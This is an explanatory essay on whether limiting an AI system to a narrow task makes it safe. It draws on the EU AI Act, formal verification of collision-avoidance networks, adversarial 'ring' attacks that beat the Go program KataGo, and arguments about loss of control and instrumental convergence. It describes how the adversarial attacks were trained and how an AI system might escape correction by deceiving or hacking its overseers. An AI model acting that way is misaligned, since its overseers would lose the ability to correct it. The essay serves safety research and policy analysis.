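# Does Limiting an AI System to a Narrow Task Make It Safe?

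## What a bounded task scope is and how it could make a system safer

The task scope of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the set of inputs, outputs, users and settings that its makers intend for it. A spam filter has a small scope, since it only takes in emails and labels them "spam" or "not spam". The scope of a chatbot such as ChatGPT includes nearly anything a person can put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) calls AI narrow if its designers meant it for one specific task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks. It is not obvious whether narrow systems are safer, as many people believe, or what would make them safer.

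Some law already assumes that a narrow task limits risk. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on AI in a list of high-risk uses, but a provider can avoid them if its system performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicate applications. Recital 53 of the Act justifies this exemption on the grounds that these tasks are "of such narrow and limited nature that they pose only limited risks". Providers declare for themselves that their systems qualify, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission does want the exemption read strictly. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, it no longer applies when the system is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

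In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI development (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) had already argued for preventing both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at almost every cognitive task) and building something else instead. Proposals like these need a way to decide which AI to ban, and breadth of task is an obvious criterion.

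The question also matters now because a narrow tool takes labelled data and specialist engineers to build, whereas a new application of a general-purpose model takes little more than writing a prompt. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this point about British policing and recommends that police forces prefer a narrow tool wherever a viable one exists. The market may be moving the other way. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a paper on language models in policing, predicts that most police tools will rest on general commercial models and notes that further training of those models for police work is rare. A force that asks for a single-purpose tool may well receive a general model that is merely labelled as one.

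### Four meanings of "narrow"

People use "narrow" in at least four senses, and a system can be narrow in one and broad in the others.

One kind of bound limits what the system can do. A chess program on a phone, for example, takes a board position and returns a move. No user can get it to draft a letter, because no part of it can write one.

A system's validated scope is the part of its task scope in which someone has measured its performance. Suppose the makers of a plant-identification app measured its accuracy only on photographs of European wildflowers. Those flowers are the app's validated scope. If a user photographs a tropical orchid, the app may still return the name of a European wildflower.

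A bounded scope can also limit what the system has access to. A calendar assistant may run on a language model with very broad abilities but have the password to only one calendar and no access to its owner's email or bank account.

Finally, "narrow" can refer to what the operator has told the system to do. A shop may instruct its chatbot to discuss only orders and returns, even though the underlying model can still translate poetry and write code.

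The limits in these cases are either enforced or stated. A system cannot cross an enforced limit because it lacks the access or the capability. The chess program and the calendar assistant have enforced limits, although a bug or a carelessly configured account can still undo the calendar assistant's. A stated limit exists only in a label, a contract or an instruction, like the one the shop gave its chatbot. It works to the extent that users and the model follow it.

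Testing shows how a system performs on certain inputs but doesn't restrict it to them. Somebody has to set that boundary, either by printing "European wildflowers only" on the box or by adding a check that rejects unfamiliar photographs. Regulators set a written boundary when they clear a medical device for an intended use (a purpose and a population), and makers of automated vehicles do the same when they declare an operating domain of roads, weather and speeds. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, the law firm Gowling WLG reports, a provider cannot count on written limits such as disclaimers or a narrow description to keep its system out of the high-risk class.

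### Where the boundary blurs

None of this divides AI systems cleanly into two groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, although it looks specialized. The report's reason is that scientists can adapt models of this type to many jobs within structural biology, from predicting how proteins interact to designing small ring-shaped peptides. The previous edition, Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), still counts a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone has adapted it to a narrower set of tasks. Relins and Birks similarly say that the classification should follow "the model, not the wrapper", and they extend this to any chain of software in which a general model performs even one step.

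Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, instead defines narrowness by who adapts the system, regardless of how many tasks it performs. A system is narrow in a given setting if, whenever the setting changes and the system's behaviour has to change with it, a human makes the change from outside. Most large language models then count as narrow, since people have to re-prompt or retrain them when circumstances change. A chatbot that writes both sonnets and tax advice therefore counts as narrow under this definition, even though AlphaFold 3 counts as general under the previous one.

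Kriuk's definition is a poor guide to how much damage a system could do, because it deliberately separates narrowness from capability. In everyday usage, a narrow system is one that developers built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, which is closer to what legislators and buyers have in mind. But Kriuk's definition makes clear, as the everyday usage does not, that a person has to notice when the world changes around a system that cannot adjust itself.

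### Shift, automation bias and loss of control

The thing to notice is usually a distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Kriuk distinguishes four forms, and the spam filter can illustrate them all. Here, *x* is an email and *y* is the correct verdict on it.

- In covariate shift, the mix of emails P(*x*) changes while the right verdict for any given email, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. The filter's owner takes a job abroad and starts to receive mail in Portuguese.
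- In label shift, the share of spam P(*y*) changes, though spam and honest mail each look as they did before.
- In concept drift, P(*y* | *x*) itself changes. The owner begins to want the newsletters that used to be a nuisance.
- In adversarial shift, someone chooses *x* in order to cause an error, as spammers do when they reword a message until it gets through.

Label shift can make a system's outputs much less reliable even when the system and its task stay the same. Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail. If half of 1,000 emails are spam, it flags 475 of them correctly and 5 honest ones by mistake, so about 1% of its flags are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 are spam, it flags 19 correctly and about 10 honest ones by mistake, so about a third of its flags are wrong. Narrowing a system's task does not prevent this or the other three forms of shift.

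Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, over other available evidence. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign, or a writer might skip proofreading because the spell-checker underlined nothing. The second kind of error is harder to guard against because there is nothing on the screen to question.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three conditions for it: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A narrow system may not meet the first condition if it has few abilities, or the third if it has little access. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access (the channels through which a system can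 affect the world) from permissions (the actions its operators have authorised), and an operator can restrict both without changing the model. They also describe a passive loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes even though no system resists it. A large number of narrow systems could contribute to this.

### Reliability and safety

A reliable system does its task consistently under the conditions it was designed for. Safety means that nobody comes to harm. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, accuses the 2025 International AI Safety Report of confusing the two. Dobbe draws on Nancy Leveson, who pioneered the use of system safety, the engineering discipline of finding and controlling hazards, in software. Leveson holds that a single component can be reliable, but safety is a property only of the whole arrangement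 of machines, people and procedures.

Reliability and safety can therefore each occur without the other. A face-recognition system that identifies people almost perfectly can do harm because it works, if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather models in aviation are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Some of Dobbe's language is stronger than the argument supports (the brief calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron"), but the distinction is sound and matters for narrow systems in particular. A bounded task most directly helps a developer make a component reliable, but whether safety follows depends on what surrounds the component. Dobbe still favours simpler models for many safety-critical jobs, because engineers can analyse them and design safeguards around them.

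### A sum for harm from malfunction

A short formula helps to keep these pieces apart. It is home-made bookkeeping and not an established model from safety engineering:

expected harm per use = [(1 − q) · e_in + q · e_out] · m · h

Here q is the share of uses outside the validated scope. The error rate is e_in inside that scope and e_out outside it. The chance that nobody catches an error is m, and the average harm from an uncaught error is h.

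Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of uses fall outside the validated scope (q = 0.05), and that the system errs on 2% of uses inside the scope and 30% outside it. In 1,000 uses, it would make 950 × 0.02 = 19 errors inside the scope and 50 × 0.30 = 15 outside, or 34 in total. The 5% of uses outside the scope would produce 44% of the errors, and a buyer who had seen only the 2% test result would get an error rate of 3.4%. If reviewers missed a quarter of the errors (m = 0.25), 8.5 would go uncaught, compared with 25.5 if they missed three quarters (m = 0.75).

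Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change from the starting case | Errors per 1,000 uses | Uncaught, m = 0.25 | Uncaught, m = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 | 8.5 | 25.5 |
| Error rate inside the scope halves (e_in = 0.01) | 24.5 | 6.1 | 18.4 |
| Every use stays inside the scope (q = 0) | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Use outside the scope doubles (q = 0.10) | 48 | 12 | 36 |

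With these numbers, keeping the system within its scope prevents more harm than halving its error rate there. Errors outside the scope outnumber those inside once q exceeds e_in / (e_in + e_out), which is 6.25% here. Better checking prevents more harm than either, because lowering m from 0.75 to 0.25 removes two thirds of the harm in every row. Other inputs would give a different ranking.

Using a single m is a simplification, since reviewers may catch errors at different rates inside and outside the scope. If they miss a quarter of the 19 errors inside the scope and three quarters of the 15 outside it, 19 × 0.25 + 15 × 0.75 = 16 errors go uncaught, and 70% of those come from the 5% of uses outside the scope. Reviewers might instead catch a larger share of the errors outside the scope, if strange cases produce strange outputs that stand out, and arithmetic can't determine which pattern holds.

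The four meanings of "narrow" relate to different terms in the sum. Limited abilities and limited access tend to keep h low, since a program that can only label an email cannot empty a bank account. Instructions can lower q if people and models follow them. Testing doesn't change any term by itself, but it reveals e_in and shows where the region that q measures begins. The value of h depends partly on the tool and partly on how people use it. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary, which is an administrative convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* excludes narrow AI from its scope but still lists car crashes, biased hiring and harmful treatment recommendations among the harms narrow systems can lead to.

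The formula leaves out deliberate misuse, which is a large omission. The persecutor's face-recognition system makes no errors, so the formula scores its harm at zero. Another large omission is loss of control, where the harm does not come in separate uses that a reviewer could check one by one. The formula also measures harm per use, so a cheap tool with a low score can still do great damage in total if millions of people rely on it.

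Narrowing a system's task could therefore relate to safety in three ways. It may reduce harm by itself, so that of two systems with the same testing and the same reviewers, the one with fewer abilities and less access would do less damage. It may instead only make other safety work possible. A fixed task lets someone measure e_in, notice when q rises and train people to catch the errors, but a police force that bought a narrow tool and skipped that work would be no safer. Or it may do neither, because people gradually start using the tool outside its scope without anyone monitoring it, reviewers trust it more because it is specialized, and the worst harm comes from later decisions that the scope never covered.

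## The case that a narrow task makes safety testable

The best-developed argument for narrow systems is that their makers can find out how often they fail, whether or not they fail less often than general ones. Relins and Birks go further and argue that developers can hardly build a narrow system without finding this out.

Before developers can train a tool to estimate, for example, whether a person leaving prison will be convicted again within two years, they have to decide what counts as reoffending and collect past cases with known outcomes. Those outcomes define the correct answers. Training then reduces the loss, a number that measures the gap between the tool's predictions and the recorded outcomes. Because training depends on this measurement, the developers measure accuracy from the start.

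Once developers can count a tool's errors, they can count them separately for different groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people who never reoffend, a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly marks 15% of white people and 30% of Black people as high-risk. A single overall error rate would hide this gap. After finding it, the developers can look for the cause in the training data, give more weight to cases that are too rare there, or add a fairness constraint to the training.

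Testers can also find out which inputs most affect a score by changing one at a time and measuring how much the score changes. If a person's postcode affects the score more than their criminal record does, the tool may have learned something about where the police patrol. Developers can avoid the need for this testing by choosing a type of model that is simple enough to read directly.

The small output helps with responsibility too. The tool returns one score and a parole officer makes the decision, so an organisation can write down what the machine contributed and who answers for the rest. Developers can publish the uses they have validated and the weaknesses they know of in a short document called a model card. (Relins and Birks also think that people can oversee such outputs well, which is a claim about people and needs its own evidence.)

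Developers do all this work whether or not they think of it as safety work, and Relins and Birks regard that as the main advantage of a narrow tool. They also argue that when many systems perform the same task, findings about one carry over to others, so a police force that buys a face-matching tool can draw on years of research on how face matching goes wrong. They add that because narrow tools are costly to build, there are few enough of them for regulators and auditors to keep up.

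The point about cost is weaker than the rest because it depends on the current cost of data and engineers. If software tools make custom models cheap to build, auditors will have a very large number of narrow systems to examine, although each one will still be measurable.

Relins and Birks concede that none of this guarantees safety, and they cite the record of narrow AI in criminal justice as proof. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an example from predictive policing, in which developers add fairness metrics to a model that predicts crime. Officers who use the model still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police, and those arrests become training data for the next version. The model's measured accuracy could even rise, since it predicts arrests and the police patrol the areas it flags. A fixed task gives developers a definition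 of a correct answer, but that definition may be wrong, and testing the model against it will not reveal the error.

### The curse of flexibility

Dobbe's case for simpler systems starts from complexity. Space limits how many functions a mechanical control can have, because each one needs more rods and gears. Software has no such limit, so designers keep adding functions until people can no longer understand the result. Leveson named this the "curse of flexibility". *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), which Dobbe co-wrote, applies the idea to large language models and quotes Leveson's distinction between what software can accomplish and what it can accomplish safely. Dobbe's 2025 brief calls generative AI the epitome of the curse.

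Adding functions creates hazards partly because functions can interfere with one another. A program with 5 functions has 10 pairs that might interact badly, and a program with 20 has 190. Even functions that engineers add for safety can interfere with others. In flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft in the 1980s, the control program worked perfectly, and every software problem was in the much more complex code that managed two redundant versions of it.

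The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up shortly after launch in 1996, used guidance software from the older Ariane 4 that included an alignment routine with no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 5 flew a different early trajectory, which produced a much larger value in that routine than engineers had expected for Ariane 4. The guidance unit reported a failure and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

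Every line of that routine was correct for the rocket that engineers had written it for. Leveson, whom Dobbe quotes, traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. On this view, the most dangerous situation is when nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Outsourcing makes this more likely because it separates the programmers from the people who know the setting. A hospital that builds on another company's general model is far removed from the people who trained the model.

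Fewer functions mean fewer requirements to get wrong, whether or not anybody tests the system. But the remaining requirements can still be wrong, as one was in the Ariane routine, which had a very small job. Leveson does not treat simplicity as enough either. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, she doubted that the US Department of Defense would remove unnecessary complexity from its most crucial nuclear systems, and added that losses come as much from an inability to manage systems as from technical flaws.

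### Proving that an error cannot happen

Researchers have proved that one narrow system cannot make certain errors. The system, ACAS Xu, tells unmanned aircraft when and how sharply to turn to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an early prototype of these networks in *Reluplex*.

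Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: its distance, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

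Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so infinitely many encounters lie between the simulated ones, and a network could give a wrong output in any of them.

A provable property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet everywhere in that region. One of the ten properties Katz and colleagues checked is about head-on encounters. Its region covers encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The condition is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on.

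At those speeds the two aircraft reach each other in less than a second, so the proof rules out only a last-moment all-clear. It does not show that the networks give their advice early enough, or that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid the collision. Katz and colleagues suggest proving this by combining their method with an existing analysis of how the aircraft move.

### How the solver works

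The solver, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, which is an input inside the region that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineers have a concrete case to study. If it establishes that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

Most of this search is easy. A network consists largely of weighted sums, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, copes with those very well. The trouble comes from the function that each hidden node applies to its sum, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

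ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

If the sum is positive, the node is active and outputs it unchanged, and if the sum is negative, the node is inactive and outputs 0. The node is linear in either state, so one could fix the state of every node, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for every combination of states. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

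A toy network shows how a solver can skip most of them. It has one input *x* and two hidden nodes, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and its output *y* is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1.

- The first node receives *x*, which is never negative here, so it always outputs *x*.
- The second node receives −*x*, which is never positive here, so it always outputs 0.
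- That leaves *y* = *x*. A counterexample would need *y* > 1 and *x* ≤ 1 at the same time, which is impossible, so the property holds.

The limits on the input determined the state of both nodes, so the engineer didn't have to check all four combinations. If *x* could range from −1 to 1, either node could be in either state, and the proof would take more work.

Reluplex delays that work as long as it can. It treats a node's values before and after the ReLU as separate variables, allows them to be inconsistent at first, and repairs the mismatch during the simplex search. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only after repairing the same node five times. Each split tightens the limits on other nodes. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest.

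The problem is NP-complete, so every known method will be too slow on some networks. On the ACAS Xu networks, the solver finished most of the checks. Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. A seventh, about distant and slow intruders, held on 41 of 45 networks after about four and a half days of computing, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that covered almost the whole input range of one network.

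The two remaining properties turned out to be false. For one, the solver found an input on which a network departed from the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The other property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. The flaw in this case was in the requirement, and a solver can't detect that kind of flaw because it only checks whether a property holds, not whether it is the right property to check.

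In the earlier sum for expected harm, a proof like this reduces the error rate inside the validated scope (e_in) to zero for one kind of error in one region, which no amount of sampling can do. A small technical reservation is that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards that kept the rounding error small but did not strictly guarantee a correct result.

### How far proofs reach now

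*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It still cites the nine-year-old ACAS Xu result as the sign that the technique could work on real-world networks.

Proofs are limited by computing time and by the need to define exactly which inputs they cover. An engineer can define a head-on encounter by giving a range for each of five numbers, but nobody can define "photographs that contain a pedestrian" by giving a range for each pixel, so there is no defined set of inputs over which to prove that a network always detects the pedestrian.

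Researchers can instead prove a weaker property called local robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to one particular input alters the network's answer. Katz and colleagues tried this at five points in the input space of one ACAS Xu network. At one point, a change of at most 0.05 in each input was enough to alter the advice. At another, they proved in about four hours that changes of up to 0.1 never did. Such a result covers only the neighbourhood of one input. They could prove a global version, which covers all inputs, only for small networks. *Position* (2025) argues that certificates of robustness do not yet make a model secure.

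A proof therefore needs a network that a solver can handle and a requirement that someone can write as a set of inequalities. A narrow task makes both more likely. A model that summarises witness statements will probably meet neither condition. It is hard to see, for example, what inequality would define a misleading summary.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

A task with only five numbers per encounter is close to the best case for the argument that narrowness makes safety testable. The board game Go is a harder test of the argument, because its rules are just as precise but it has enormously many possible positions.

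In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A Go program can only place a stone or pass, and nobody disputes who won. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, plays far better than any human.

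In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, another Go program. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's weights.

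The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

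Researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server without computer help. As far as Wang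 and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although KataGo had been in wide use since 2019.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was the KataGo developers' own defence, after much more training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design had caused the weakness.

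| Defence | Attacker | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (2022 network) | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
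| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions per move for the December 2023 network. All the successful attacks in the table except the "gift" attack are versions of the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer confirmed this for two of the less obvious ones. Humans handle the variations easily once they know the idea, but KataGo apparently had not learned the general idea of a ring-shaped group even after training on many examples.

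The defences did help. More lookahead brought the drop from 81% to 4%, and attackers generally needed more computing power than before. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as defending against them in the nine-round experiment. *Position* describes the same cycle across machine learning, in which defenders block the last attack and the next attacker needs to find only one gap.

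The passing trick is the exception, because a single rule eliminated it. People could specify exactly what KataGo should not do and enforce that limit in code. No one has written an equally simple rule for recognising every dangerous ring.

### A narrow task with an enormous input space

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Dividing each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into 100 steps would give a grid of 10¹⁰ points, and a computer could try them all. Both tasks are narrow in the everyday sense, but tests can nearly cover the input space only for ACAS Xu.

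This weakens the step from "the task is fixed" to "we know the error rate". KataGo's results against strong players are a good guide to how it plays in the positions they reach. Ring positions are legal, so they belong to its task scope, but KataGo had evidently learned too little about them from self-play. They were outside its validated scope, and nobody knew this. Their rarity in ordinary games offers no protection against an attacker who seeks them out. This matters a great deal for a spam filter or a fraud detector, but less for a hospital scanner, because patients are not trying to fool it.

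The Go example also supports Relins and Birks in one respect, because the fixed task made the flaw measurable, even though it didn't prevent the flaw or make it easy to remove. Every game ended in a clear win or loss, so Wang and colleagues could train an attacker automatically and measure its success rate over more than a thousand games. They could then see what had gone wrong and check whether a repair worked. This would be much harder with a tool that writes intelligence summaries, since people would first have to agree on which summaries were bad.

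Many narrow systems in use have input spaces closer in size to that of Go than to that of ACAS Xu. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms has one task, but its input is millions of pixels. Its developers cannot try every image or describe every tumour in inequalities, so they test it on a sample of patients, and the result holds for patients and scanners similar to those in the sample.

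## The case that narrow systems stay under human control

KataGo's developers patched and retrained it whenever they chose, and its superhuman skill at Go gave it no way to stop them. A program that can only place a stone or pass cannot copy itself to another computer or talk an engineer out of switching it off. Some researchers argue more generally that an AI system cannot escape correction without several kinds of competence at once, however well it does its own task.

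People correct an AI system by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off. The argument is that a system could prevent this only by interfering with those people or the machines they use, for example by deceiving the people or hacking the machines. Doing this against people who are trying to stop it takes wide knowledge and long-range planning. A system built for one task lacks much of both, and it does not gain them by getting better at the task.

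This argument does not cover ordinary malfunctions. If a hospital replaces its scanners and its mammogram program starts to miss tumours, the staff still control the program and can switch it off, but patients may die before anyone notices the errors.

### From tool AI to AI services

An early version of the argument concerned what a system does with its answers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore.

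In Karnofsky's account, such a program first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then does something with the result. A "tool" displays the action and its likely consequences, while an "agent" carries the action out. Programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, so they can have a program calculate an action without carrying it out. Karnofsky thought they could do the same with artificial general intelligence, and that this would make it far safer.

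A tool of this kind has limited access to the world, but it does not have to be narrow. It could answer questions about anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the charity, replied in a comment on the essay that calling a system a tool does not make its mathematics much easier to get right, though he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer. A general adviser has to predict how people will respond to its advice, and its makers have to define good advice. An adviser rewarded for accurate predictions can score well with predictions that come true because people hear them, as another commenter pointed out. One rewarded for plans that users like can score well by leaving out the drawbacks.

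These problems come from a system's breadth, so they are a stronger objection to Karnofsky's general tool than to a narrow one. For example, a route planner with no model of its user's beliefs cannot work out a convincing lie.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) replaces the general adviser with a large collection of AI services. One might translate, another design aircraft parts, and others would build and test new services. The collection is general because it can produce a new service whenever someone needs one. No single service has to improve itself or pursue plans in the world, and Drexler sees little extra value in building an agent that does.

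Drexler's main example is a translation service, whose task ends once it has translated a text. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would improve its translations. Drexler argues that this knowledge would not make the service dangerous, because developers would optimise it for quality and efficiency, and any computation it spent on something else would be wasted.

The short duration of the task also matters. Many researchers expect a system with almost any long-term goal to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with nearly everything. They call this instrumental convergence. Drexler answers that it applies to goals that extend indefinitely into the future, not to a task that ends with the last sentence of a document.

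Drexler's translator is therefore narrow in its task but not in its knowledge, which makes its safety harder to check than KataGo's. Anyone can see that KataGo has only two kinds of output. The translator might know a great deal about how people manipulate each other, and its safety depends on whether training has left it without any goal beyond the current text. Drexler lists "ample risks", including that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of such services need further study.

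### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). People have all three, so a system that matched them in each could replace them outright.

A system with only one of these properties is the least worrying. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre gives the examples of an auction-bidding bot, which is only autonomous, a small language model, which is only general, and AlphaGo, a Go program that is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and need serious effort to manage. Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human ability, and calls everything short of that "Tool AI".

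Aguirre grants that tools are not automatically safe. In Aguirre's comparison, a chainsaw can take off a leg but will not turn on its owner as a pet tiger might. For tools that act on their own, Aguirre wants developers to state the probability of failure and justify that figure. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. As with the aircraft networks, such proofs are so far feasible only for small programs and simple properties.

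Aguirre concedes in a footnote to the chapter that pushing any one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be deliberately weak at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do.

A ban on superintelligence, such as the one Senator Sanders announced, has to write this kind of distinction into law. Aguirre would cap the computation used to train and run AI, hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and shield the makers of more limited systems from that liability. Computation measures a system's size rather than its breadth, but narrow systems can use far less of it than general ones. Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train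 GPT-4, a large language model from 2023. He returned to the case in May 2026 in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the problem slightly differently. They claim that a system needs three things to pose a risk of losing control:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to it.
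- **Goal-directedness** means that it prefers some outcomes to others. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has simply learned the probabilities in its data has no preference, but it acquires one if its developers give twice as much weight to one class.
- **Intelligence** covers its knowledge and its ability to reason with it.

These correspond closely to the opportunity, propensity and capability in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each comes in degrees, and Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They want to build a system without goals, called Scientist AI, that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

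Bengio and colleagues also discuss agents that do have goals but know little outside their field. Developers can train such an agent on a limited dataset, or on examples from a single field generated by a safe general system. If the training data leaves out fields such as persuasion and hacking, Bengio and colleagues expect strong assurance that the agent "cannot by itself escape human control", even if it is superhuman at its job. Its operators can then restrict its actions to the same field, such as driving a car or running a robot in a drug laboratory, and have a second AI check each action before it happens.

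They conclude that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if the agents' limits make the risk small enough, but that some risk remains. A narrow agent could cooperate with others that have the skills it lacks, or find a way to create a more capable version of itself. They consider a system with no goals even safer.

A 2025 proposal called Bounded AI calls for systems that are good enough to be very useful but too weak, in at least some abilities, to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to show that a system's effects are limited, both inside its field and beyond it, and that people can interrupt them. They would need stronger evidence of interruptibility for systems whose possible effects are larger or less certain. They would assess the whole system, because software around a model can add abilities that the model lacks.

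This rules out fields that people understand too poorly to set limits in, and the proposal gives automating AI safety research as an example. It also lists fields, including medical research and psychotherapy, where helpful abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones. Part of its case relies on the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, when a model could answer doctoral-level science questions but not play perfect noughts and crosses. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so developers can no longer count on such gaps existing unless they create them deliberately.

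### Which premises are empirical

The control argument includes two conceptual claims. By definition, a system can escape correction only by affecting the people or machines that would correct it. And great skill at one task does not logically guarantee skill at anything else.

In practice, some tasks seem to require broader knowledge than others. A system can play Go without knowing anything about people. Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough for the road, though driving looks like a single task. Drexler's translator would improve with knowledge of nearly everything. For tasks like these, developers have a commercial incentive to give systems broad abilities, which weakens the argument because it depends on systems lacking them.

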